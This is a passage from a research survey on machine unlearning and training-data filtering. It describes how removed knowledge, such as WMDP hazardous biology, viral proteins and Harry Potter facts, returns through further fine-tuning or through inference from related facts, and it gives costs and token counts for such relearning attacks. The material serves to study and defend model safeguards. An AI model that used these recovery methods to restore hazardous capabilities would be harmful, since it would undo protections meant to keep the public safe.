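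The experiment's narrow target was the years, a list of separate facts. Its wide target was MMLU, whose subjects were sorted into ten broad categories, five of which were removed. Training on four of the removed categories restored the model's knowledge of the fifth, so removing several whole fields at once gave no protection when the method only hid the knowledge.

A model might also hide facts one at a time, which would make the test less sensitive. To check this, the researchers taught a model the birthdays of invented people and trained it to withhold some while still answering about others. They designed the training so that the withheld birthdays had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The researchers caution that this artificial case may reveal little about models that hide facts in other ways.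 If a method hid every fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not restore the others, so failing to recover knowledge this way doesn't prove that it is gone.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that a model can relearn removed text when trained on text from outside the forget set. They made a Llama model memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, used unlearning to remove it, and then trained the model on general facts about the main characters, none of which quoted the novel. They gave the model the first halves of 15 passages and scored how closely its continuations matched the book, from 0 to 1. With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.19 after unlearning and rose to 0.78 after the extra training. With four other methods, the final scores were lower but still between 0.44 and 0.72.

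Hu and colleagues also removed WMDP knowledge from Zephyr-7B and then trained it on a small amount of public text about related subjects that didn't directly answer the test questions. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 before removal, 1.27 after gradient ascent, and 6.2 after the extra training. After removal with RMU, multiple-choice accuracy came back easily, but they could not effectively restore the model's ability to complete sentences.

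A toy experiment suggests why training on related text can bring back removed knowledge. Researchers trained a model on long lists of first names in which "Mark" often came straight after "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". If the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, the model produced "Mark" again every time. It did so 23% of the time if the pair had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Strongly associated pieces of knowledge seem to come back together. This may support removing rare facts, since they have few associations, but lists of names are very different from real knowledge.

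### Related topics or similar sentences

Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the new text is related to what the model lost. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the text's sentences matters more than its topic.

Yoon and colleagues first reexamined a benchmark that had supported the topic explanation. Its sets of closely related text were larger, so models trained on them for longer. When Yoon and colleagues trained on each set for the same number of steps and used the best result reached during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared. On one Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

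Then they made a model forget the full names of some fictitious authors. Training it on other facts about those authors, such as their birthplaces, restored far fewer of the names than training it on similarly worded questions about the names of different authors. This happened with all three unlearning methods they tried, and in one case the facts about the same authors restored none of the names.

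This weakens the argument that removing a whole domain slows relearning. If the model has mainly learned not to answer one type of question, training can reverse that without rebuilding anything from the surrounding knowledge. Yoon and colleagues instead reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, which made the removal more durable and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

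Most of the methods in these experiments were available by 2024. Later methods such as CIR have removed knowledge more durably, at least for short lists of facts, but the largest improvements in durability have come from changing pretraining.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models without the target material, so the models had little hidden knowledge for further training to uncover. As a baseline, which earlier relearning tests lacked, they also trained an unfiltered model with the same design on the same amount of text.

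Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text. The last 50 billion formed a shorter final stage with a larger share of scientific and instructional text. The two main filters differed only in this final stage:

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage | Removed every document that the keyword search flagged (8.42%) | Same |
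| Final stage | Removed every flagged document (9.36%) | Removed flagged documents only if a classifier also rejected them (4.96%) |

On a test set of labeled documents, the keyword search alone, before the classifier's review, had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. It caught nearly all the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

Precision on the real training data was probably lower still. In another version, O'Brien and colleagues removed flagged documents only if the classifier rated them more likely than not to be on target, which removed 0.94% of the documents in the main stage. By that standard, the strong filter removed about nine documents for every one that belonged to the target. It was meant to remove a hazardous subfield, but it also removed a good deal of the biology around it.

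The strong filter lowered the model's average score on general tests by at most about half a percentage point, and the model with the weak filter scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model. On a set of WMDP biology questions that excludes the easily guessed ones, accuracy fell from 43% to 35% with the strong filter and 34% with the weak one. When the models had to rate each answer separately instead of seeing all four options, accuracy fell from 36% to 24% with the strong filter and 27% with the weak one, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The strong filter therefore wasn't clearly better than the weak one, even though it removed nearly twice as many documents in the final stage.

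O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on text about the target. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards for finished models had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by *circuit breaking*, which, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's activations on harmful text.

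The contrast was even clearer after training on ordinary Wikipedia text. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models didn't improve. Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects couldn't have taught them that biology, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place. Honest users often fine-tune open models for their own purposes, and they could remove a safeguard this way without meaning to.

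The 10,000-step figure calls for caution because the experiment stopped there, and because Maiwald and colleagues describe the same result as the amount of training it takes to *recover* the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training the unfiltered model soon after it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so it wasn't very knowledgeable and a filtered model had little to relearn. We don't know how long the protection would last in a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

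### What filtering does not prevent

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtered models could use information in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking helped because it interferes with the model's ability to process text about the subject at all. Combining it with filtering protected the models against several kinds of attack better than either method did alone. However, no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and helpful text in the prompt.

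For a closed model, the ability to use supplied information can be an advantage, because a company could give only trusted users access to a database on the missing subject, without training a second model. For an open model, the same ability means that filtering offers little protection when the information is easy to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little in such cases, since a person could read the search results directly.

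O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about the target, an idea similar to one Roger had suggested. It made the models slightly slower to learn the real material, but it didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised their WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. This doesn't rule out Roger's idea, because they generated the false documents one at a time without trying to make them consistent with each other.

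### How much protection 300 million tokens gives

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attack used "not a very large amount" of training in absolute terms. It used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

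Data may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expertise, and that truly hazardous material could be even harder to collect. If so, filtering would stop people who lack the material but do much less against those who have it. O'Brien and colleagues don't know how good the data would have to be, which is probably the most important unknown in judging how much a filter protects.

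Protein models can relearn removed knowledge cheaply when the missing data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion parameters. Public databases contain the missing sequences, and restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 of computing even for the largest model, although the cost rose with model size. The same may not hold for language models, because text about a dangerous subject is less neatly organized.

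### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering only withholds text from a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could make knowledge harder to relearn by also training against it during pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they tried to remove knowledge of medicine and keep knowledge of biology. Their largest model had 1.03 billion parameters.

The method works like this:

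1. A classifier ranks the training documents by how medical they are, and the developer removes the most medical ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.
2. The model trains normally on the rest.
3. After every 50 normal steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents.

The damage to the model's general abilities was limited, possibly because normal training kept reinforcing everything else between the suppression steps.

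Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such papers. They also applied RMU to the filtered models for comparison.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
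| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

At the largest size, DETER raised the number of tokens needed to relearn the removed knowledge more than twentyfold over filtering alone, while RMU raised it by less than 50%. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents roughly doubled the number needed.

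A model's apparent ignorance may be a poor predictor of how long that ignorance will last. Before fine-tuning, the largest model did slightly worse on medical questions after RMU than after DETER, but the RMU version needed only about one fourteenth as many tokens to relearn the medical text.

Another of Glarou and Jaggi's experiments showed this even more clearly. Training software tracks running averages of past corrections to the weights, and Glarou and Jaggi normally used separate averages for suppression and ordinary training. When they used shared averages instead in a 224-million-parameter model, suppression raised the loss on medical text about three times as much. But the model then needed fewer tokens to recover, and suppression did far more damage to its performance on biology. A developer who compared the two versions only by their medical scores would have picked the worse one.

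Even with the twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the model, and every method compared eventually lost its protection. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology. Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting, and they don't claim that the trend will continue in larger models or apply to truly hazardous knowledge.

### Why these results cannot rank the levels

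It is tempting to put these results in order of breadth and conclude that wider removals last longer. Lists of facts came back almost at once in 2024, and a hazardous subfield held out for 10,000 steps in 2025. But the experiments differ in much more than level:

| Work | Target | When the developer intervened | Parameters | Sign of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Lists of facts, groups of academic subjects | After training | 8 billion | Correct answers about other removed facts |
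| Hu and colleagues | A novel, fictitious authors, WMDP subfields | After training | Up to 8 billion | Missing names, passages and answers |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Before pretraining | 6.9 billion | Answers to WMDP questions |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Before and during pretraining | Up to 1 billion | Prediction of medical papers |

Ranking filters by how many tokens a model needs to relearn the removed knowledge can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues removed a subfield, and their filtered models resisted about 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi removed a whole domain, which advocates expect to last longer, but their largest filtered model needed only 0.10 million tokens to recover. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models had to do different things to count as recovered. Glarou and Jaggi's filter also left a lot of biology and some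 medical text in the training data, so their models may have started close to the goal.

There is much better evidence for the effect of *when* the developer intervenes, because several researchers compared methods on the same target with models of the same size. O'Brien and colleagues found that the effects of filtering lasted far longer than those of circuit breaking. Rathi and Radford found token filtering about ten times as resistant to relearning as unlearning applied to a finished model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that models resisted relearning about as well after GRAM's removable groups of neurons were deleted as filtered models did, and much better than models that underwent unlearning after training. That test used only about half a million tokens of further training per subject, and they expect even filtered models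 to recover partially with substantially more.

The timing and level of removal also tend to go together for practical reasons. Filtering training data works well for a subject that fills whole documents, but removing one fact this way would require finding every page that mentions it. Unlearning a finished model requires only a list of examples. The durable results therefore come mostly from subfields and domains, and we have little idea how long a single fact would stay out of a model after thorough filtering.

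How quickly a model relearns what was removed also depends on the kind of target. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text with toxic and other harmful content filtered out, and those models didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require particular facts.

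We also can't simply correct for model size, because larger protein models needed more tokens to recover from filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi's larger language models needed slightly fewer, unless suppression was added.

A fair comparison would remove a narrow and a wide target from the same model, with the same method and at the same stage, and then measure how quickly the same hazardous part comes back. Measuring how quickly each whole target comes back could mislead, even in an otherwise perfectly matched experiment. Relearning all of medicine takes more text than relearning one treatment, but an attacker rarely needs the whole domain.

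## Whether a wider removal lasts longer

Two sets of experiments come close to that fair comparison. In each, researchers trained otherwise similar models from scratch with narrower and wider filters, then measured how quickly further training restored the same knowledge. Shilov and colleagues did this with the biology articles in Wikipedia, and Maiwald and colleagues with viral proteins. In both cases the wider filter left the model with less knowledge of the target, but there is little sign that it slowed relearning much.

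### Biology with and without its neighbors

Shilov and colleagues trained language models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's own classifier, which scores articles against 64 topics. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens.

The weak filter dropped only the biology articles. The strict filter also dropped medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain some biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on more text from the remaining topics.

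Both filters had the same target, and both models were tested on predicting the text of biology articles they had never seen. Comparing them is therefore a fairly direct test of whether wide removal provides the safety margin its advocates hope for. The strict filter could help by removing articles that the other filter would miss. For example, an article on vitamin deficiency might count as medicine but still teach the model a good deal of biology. The strict filter also removes related knowledge that might make biology easier to relearn.

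To measure relearning, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 325 steps after the weak filter and 350 after the strict one. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology, so the totals were about 85 million and 92 million tokens. Removing three more subjects increased the amount of training needed by only

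$$\frac{92 - 85}{85} \approx 8\%$$

The step counts they report are all multiples of 25, so the gap may be no more than one interval between measurements.

The removal method mattered far more than the width of the filter. When Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to the unfiltered model, its biology knowledge returned after 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. Recovery took more than six times as long with even the weak filter.

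They also measured how each method affected the model's predictions, converting differences in prediction loss into training compute to make them easier to interpret. In the table below, a compute loss of 67% means that an unfiltered model could have predicted the same text equally well with 67% less training compute. A negative number is a gain. The last row is their own method, which reserves part of the network for biology and switches it off after training.

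| | Biology tokens to relearn | Loss on biology | Loss on the three neighboring subjects | Loss on general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 85 million | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter was a bad bargain by these figures. It made the model only slightly worse at biology and slightly slower to relearn it, and the model lost most of what it would otherwise have learned about medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. (Both filters improved general subjects such as history and geography, because the models spent more of their training on them.)

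This result is limited evidence. The weak filter removed nearly everything the test could detect, so the strict filter had little room to do better. A wide filter might help more with a subject that is more thoroughly mixed into neighboring subjects. The model with the strict filter was also trained on the largest amount of general text, which may have helped it learn faster later.

The relearning test also used a lot of text. The model with the weak filter needed about 62% of the dataset's roughly 137 million tokens of biology to catch up. A model that reads so much biology is more or less learning the subject afresh, so it may not matter much whether it remembers any chemistry. Related knowledge could matter more to an attacker who has only a little text, but we can't tell this from the total number of tokens needed to catch up.

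Biology is already a domain, so the experiment compares removing a domain with removing that domain and its siblings. This is evidence about widening a removal that is already wide. It doesn't show whether removing virology lasts longer than removing only the hazardous part of virology.

### An alternative to the strict filter

Selective Gradient Masking lasted as long as the strict filter and did less damage to the neighboring subjects. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for biology, consisting of one of the 32 attention heads, which let a model use information from earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. They switched these weights off for 10% of the text without a biology label and trained on the other 90% normally.

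Earlier gradient routing blocked some gradients from flowing back through the network, which also changed what the other weights learned. Selective Gradient Masking lets the gradients through and only stops them from updating the wrong weights. This change made training much more efficient. With the earlier method, the fully trained model was about as good as the weakly filtered model had been after a fifth of its training.

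Switching off part of a network can also give some words extremely low probabilities, and the model's loss would then overstate how much knowledge was removed. Shilov and colleagues therefore adjusted the probability of each word in the vocabulary after training, for both the filtered models and their own, before comparing losses.

The method tolerates labeling errors because unlabeled target text still mostly updates the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much the other weights learn from such text, using their smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they switched off the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, about 0.7% as much. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from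 all of it. The share learned outside the reserved weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

One reason to filter at a wider level is to guard against labeling mistakes. A developer who worries that articles about medicine contain some biology could filter out medicine too. With gradient masking, the developer can keep those articles and still remove much of the biology the model would otherwise learn from them.

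Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage for GRAM, their later version of gradient routing, when they labeled only half of their training data. The filtered models still predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. GRAM reduced this to 60%, which is still far from removal. When all the labels were present, GRAM and filtering performed about equally well.

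However, masking also reduces a model's general ability somewhat, which could itself slow relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general knowledge was no better than the masked model's, and repeated the relearning test. The masked model now took about as long as the weakly filtered one, so its 8% advantage in the main comparison may not mean much. It also relearned faster at the very start, which suggests that masking hid some of the biology instead of preventing the model from learning it.

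In a repeat of the experiment with military history and warfare as the target, the balance between forgetting and damage looked much the same, but the repeat didn't include a relearning test.

### Nested filters for viral proteins

Maiwald and colleagues varied the width of the filter over a much larger range. They used the design of ESM-2, a family of models that learn about proteins by guessing hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and gave each about 315 billion tokens. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones did, and more:

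| Removed from the training data | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The second row is close to what the Evo 2 team left out, and the third is closer to the ESM3-open team's choice. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers had the budget to train only an unfiltered model and one model for each of the two widest filters.

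The narrowest filter removed a tenth of a percent of the data, and the widest removed 42 times as many sequences. On models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.102, and the widest raised it by 0.161, about 1.6 times as much.

Most of the effect fell on proteins from viruses that infect humans. Filtering out all viruses raised the loss on these proteins by 0.361 at this size, but by less than 0.03 on proteins from bacteriophages and from viruses that infect only other eukaryotes. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the unfiltered models were best at one family, the retroviruses, so filtering could raise the loss most there. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the total increase in loss. For viruses on government lists of dangerous pathogens, the increase at 650 million parameters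 was only 0.070.

When the researchers filtered out data on only some virus families, the models got worse at those families and hardly changed on the rest. This is encouraging for proposals to control a short list of data, such as Bloomfield and colleagues' framework, because models could keep most of what they learn about other viruses. It also suggests that the models didn't learn much about one family from the others, so a wider filter had little related knowledge to remove.

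Wider removal still provided some safety margin. All four filters removed the viruses that infect humans, so any difference between the filters on these viruses comes from how much of the surrounding material each one removed. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss on these viruses by 0.098 more than the narrowest did. The margin was smallest for the listed pathogens, where developers would most want one, at only 0.015.

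The margin grew with the size of the model. The next table gives the increase in loss on viral proteins from removing all viruses, and the further increase from also removing similar proteins from other organisms:

| Parameters | All viruses | Similar proteins as well |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | +0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | +0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | +0.036 |
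| 3 billion | 0.173 | +0.086 |

Removing the similar proteins made no detectable difference in the two smallest models but increased the damage by half in the largest. Larger models seem better at learning about viruses from proteins that merely resemble viral ones, so a wide filter has more learning to prevent.

Unlike the strict Wikipedia filter, the widest protein filter appeared to cause almost no unintended harm. Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's at every size. But the researchers measured this on a general sample of non-viral proteins, and the similar proteins that the widest filter removed make up only about 4% of the data, so even a large increase in their loss would barely change the average.

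### How long the protein filters held

To measure relearning, Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the missing viral proteins and tested them every 500 steps, or about 131 million tokens. Average performance on viral proteins recovered at every model size within 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the original training.

For viruses that infect humans, the model with 650 million parameters and the widest filter had already caught up at the first check, after 131 million tokens. The wide filter therefore delayed relearning by at most 131 million tokens more than a narrow one. A first check this late would miss a gain of 8%, like the one in the Wikipedia experiment, but it would have shown a large gain in the number of tokens.

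So the viruses on which filtering had the largest effect were among the quickest to relearn. The slowest were the bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, a very varied group that only the two widest filters removed completely. Relearning the listed pathogens took roughly a third as much computing as relearning that group.

Removing knowledge of all viruses looks more durable than removing only knowledge of those that infect humans when recovery is measured over the whole target, but much of the extra cost of recovery comes from relearning bacteriophages. Bacteriophages also had the most expensive recovery in the study, at $47 to $79 of computing for the model with 3 billion parameters.

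Recovery became more expensive as the models grew. Larger models learned more from each step, but not enough to make up for how much further behind filtering had put them. Relearning the slowest group took about ten times as much computing at 650 million parameters as at 150 million. A cost of $80 is far from a real obstacle, but the researchers think the cost could become one for much larger models.

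They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between filters could be due to chance. They also stopped training at 150,000 steps, while the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. The effect of filtering and the gap between the two widest filters were both still growing at that point, so longer training would probably increase both.

### From small models to large ones

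Experiments on small models probably underestimate how much a filter removes. Roland and colleagues trained language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. They suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do without the filtered text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts about the subject. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In their largest model, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have.

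If this is right, Shilov and colleagues' model was poorly suited to showing the benefits of a wide filter. It had only 254 million parameters, so much of what it learned from medical articles was presumably just general English. The protein results are consistent with this, since removing similar proteins helped only in the larger models.

The evidence on durability is harder to extrapolate because the trends with model size are opposite. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover. Larger protein models needed a larger share. Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set the amount of training. Every protein model got the same amount, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers of language models usually do. The same share of pretraining was therefore more tokens for a larger model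 only in Rathi and Radford's study.

The absolute numbers don't carry over from one study to another, since the token counts in Glarou and Jaggi and in O'Brien and colleagues are thousands of times apart. The advantage over RMU also varies. Filtering whole documents lasted more than six times as long as RMU in the Wikipedia experiment, but only 1.5 times as long in Rathi and Radford's largest models. The 8% difference between two filters is easier to believe than either total because the two models were otherwise nearly the same, though it is still one result at one small model size.

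Proteins differ from text in ways that probably make narrow filters look better than they would in a language model. A database entry for a viral protein contains only that protein, while an article about one virus will usually compare it with others, explain how cells work and mention a few treatments. Text therefore spreads knowledge about viruses across many more documents, which gives a language model more ways to learn it from what a narrow filter leaves in. A protein model also can't reason in words about what it is missing.

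Rathi and Radford varied the width of their medical filter, removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter language model at each setting. The wider filters removed more medical knowledge but also did more damage to knowledge of biology. They measured relearning only at their standard setting, so their results don't show whether a wider removal lasts longer. Glarou and Jaggi kept their document filter at 20% of tokens throughout their main comparison, so it doesn't test the effect of width either.

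The answer might also be different for much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. A wide filter would then be more useful than it was in these experiments, because it misses fewer examples. But such a model would presumably also need fewer examples to relearn the subject afterwards, and a wide filter doesn't limit the examples an attacker can supply.

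## How knowledge leaks back through related concepts

Removed knowledge can also come back without further training. Someone who gets no answer to a direct question may get one by rewording it, or by asking about things the model still knows and combining the answers. The level chosen for removal determines which related concepts stay in the model.

Leakage can follow several routes:

| Route | What the developer removed | What can still lead to it |
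|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The name of Prince Charles's son | The same question with Charles's full name |
| Inference | That Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings | Who their parents are |
| Siblings | Horses | The features that horses share with donkeys |
| Parents | One section of a medical report | The names of the patient and the hospital |
| Children | Dogs | Individual breeds, such as labradors |

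If rephrasing brings a fact back, the developer chose the right target but removed it too shallowly. A more thorough method aimed at the same fact won't help if the model can still infer the fact from other knowledge, because the target was too narrow.

### The same fact in other words

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, built a benchmark called UGBench to test whether unlearning covers more than the exact wording in the forget set. Suppose the removed fact is that Prince Charles's son is Prince William. (The example is imperfect, since Charles has two sons.) UGBench then includes four other kinds of question:

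- a reworded version, such as which person is Prince Charles's son
- a version with another name for the subject, Charles Philip Arthur George
- the reverse question, who Prince William's father is
- a question that uses the fact as a step, such as when Prince Charles's son has his birthday.

One study tested 13 unlearning methods on two models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The facts to be removed came from invented author biographies, the Harry Potter books and a collection of general knowledge. The methods consistently failed to generalize beyond the examples they trained on. After unlearning, the models could still recall paraphrases of the removed answers, and the facts were still detectable in their middle layers.

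The birthday question helps check whether a fact is gone. A model normally has to identify the son to answer it, so a correct answer suggests that the model can still use the fact it no longer states. Reverse questions also help, as they did in Peleg and colleagues' *Challenger* test.

Listing every possible rewording would take far too much work, so Wang and colleagues developed PERMU, a method that doesn't need such a list. It adds noise to the question words the model depends on most, which makes the model answer as if it had never learned the fact. Comparing the predictions with and without the noise identifies the predicted words that depend on the fact, and further training makes all of them less likely. In the best case, PERMU improved the forgetting of related questions by 40.73%.

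### Facts that imply other facts

In the tiger argument, a user supplies the parts of a missing concept, but often the model itself still has them. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls a removal *superficial* if it takes out the target fact but leaves other facts that imply it. After *deep unlearning*, nobody can deduce the target from the facts that remain.

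Their example is an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two facts out of the model can work out the third. Suppose we add one more fact to their example, that Xavier's child is Wyatt, which repeats the fatherhood from the other side. The options are then:

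| Removed | Can someone still deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child? |
|---|---|
| The target only | Yes, from the marriage and the fatherhood |
| The target and "Wyatt's father is Xavier" | Yes, because "Xavier's child is Wyatt" remains |
| The target and both statements of the fatherhood | No |
| The target and the marriage | No |

So the developer has to give up a harmless fact about either Camila's marriage or Wyatt's father.

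To define this formally, let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that the method removed, and $R$ a set of rules for drawing conclusions. If $\Omega(K \setminus U, R)$ is everything that follows from the remaining facts, a method deeply unlearns the fact $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

There are usually several smallest sets of facts whose removal achieves this. Wu and colleagues scored a method by the set $U^*$ that it came closest to removing completely:

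$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

In the table's second row, the method removed two of the three facts in one smallest set and one of the two in the other, so its recall is two thirds. A separate accuracy score measures how many of the facts outside the chosen set the model kept.

The full test had 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, a search found between 6 and 17 different smallest sets, so a developer would often have some choice about what to sacrifice.

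Some of the rules don't always hold. Xavier could have had Wyatt with somebody else, and one of the published rules counts a son-in-law as a child. But leakage doesn't require certainty, and a good guess at a dangerous detail may be enough to do harm.

The tests used four unlearning methods and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The methods could remove the target itself without much other loss. But even for a single target, they either left enough facts to deduce it or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. Larger models did better, perhaps because they capture the connections between facts better. The tests applied the deduction rules outside the model, so they measured what a person could deduce from the model's remaining facts, not whether the model would make the deduction itself.

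### Cutting the chains that lead to a fact

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) later accounted for how well a model knew the facts before unlearning. It points out that a model's grasp of rare facts varies a lot, so a test that assumes the model knew all of them can make unlearning look more effective than it was. Its evaluation uses a powerful language model as an adversary to judge whether the remaining facts still reveal the target.

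Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, went further and tried to choose automatically which supporting facts to remove. Their method, DUMIC, has three stages:

1. **Search.** Start from one end of the target fact, such as Ron Weasley, and ask the model about related people and things. Also look for names that appear in its internal activations but not in its answer. Continue from each name until some chains reach the other end, Ginny Weasley.
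2. **Select.** Have a language model check whether the facts in each chain really support the target, and keep only chains made of facts that the original model knows.
3. **Sever.** Find the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining chain, and add it to the forget set along with the target.

The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. If $u(t)$ is the confidence in fact $t$, the method picks the cut $C$ that minimizes

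$$\sum_{t \in C} u(t)$$

Suppose the model is 90% sure that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and 60% sure that he is Ginny's. DUMIC would remove the fact about Ginny, and would then also have to break the chain through their mother, Molly.

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using facts about Harry Potter characters. When they removed only the target facts, the remaining facts still reliably implied the removed ones. Removing every supporting fact did too much damage. The selected cuts achieved deep forgetting with less damage, and finding them took about 80 seconds per target.

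The model's confidence in a fact is a questionable measure of how much harm removing it would do, though. The method spares the facts the model knows best, but a student or doctor could most need the one it is least sure of. The method also can't cut a chain that its search misses.

If removing each fact on a short list also requires removing some of the facts that imply it, the list grows and the removal spreads into the rest of the subject. The problem should be smaller for measured details, because few other facts imply them. Family relationships are close to the worst case, because almost every relationship can be inferred from a few others.

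The evidence is mixed on whether well-connected facts leak the most. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models. Before unlearning, the models recalled a fact more often if it was more entangled with their other knowledge, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. They report that this relationship reversed after unlearning. If so, unlearning may disrupt well-connected facts more than isolated ones. However, someone could still infer a fact from a model's other answers even if the model fails to recall it.

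### Questions that take several steps

A model that no longer gives Tom Cruise's nationality may still correctly name the continent his country is on. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that benchmarks should test for removed facts in more varied ways than the direct questions or simple chains that earlier tests mostly used. Their August 2026 benchmark has six kinds of indirect question, each based on a pattern of logical reasoning.

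They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The facts came from Wikidata, a public database, and the Harry Potter books. GPT-4o wrote the indirect questions under instructions not to mention the removed fact, and other checks discarded questions with more than one right answer. The score for forgetting is the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{forget quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

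A score of 100% means that the model lost every answer it used to get right, and a negative score means that it improved. Two of the methods gave these results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Type of question | How it reaches the removed fact | Gradient ascent | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Asks for the fact | 72.0% | 22.0% |
| Chain | Uses the fact as a step toward another one | 82.8% | 33.0% |
| Backward | Reasons from a consequence that turns out false | 88.6% | 10.6% |
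| Elimination | Rules out the other possibilities | 33.3% | 81.3% |
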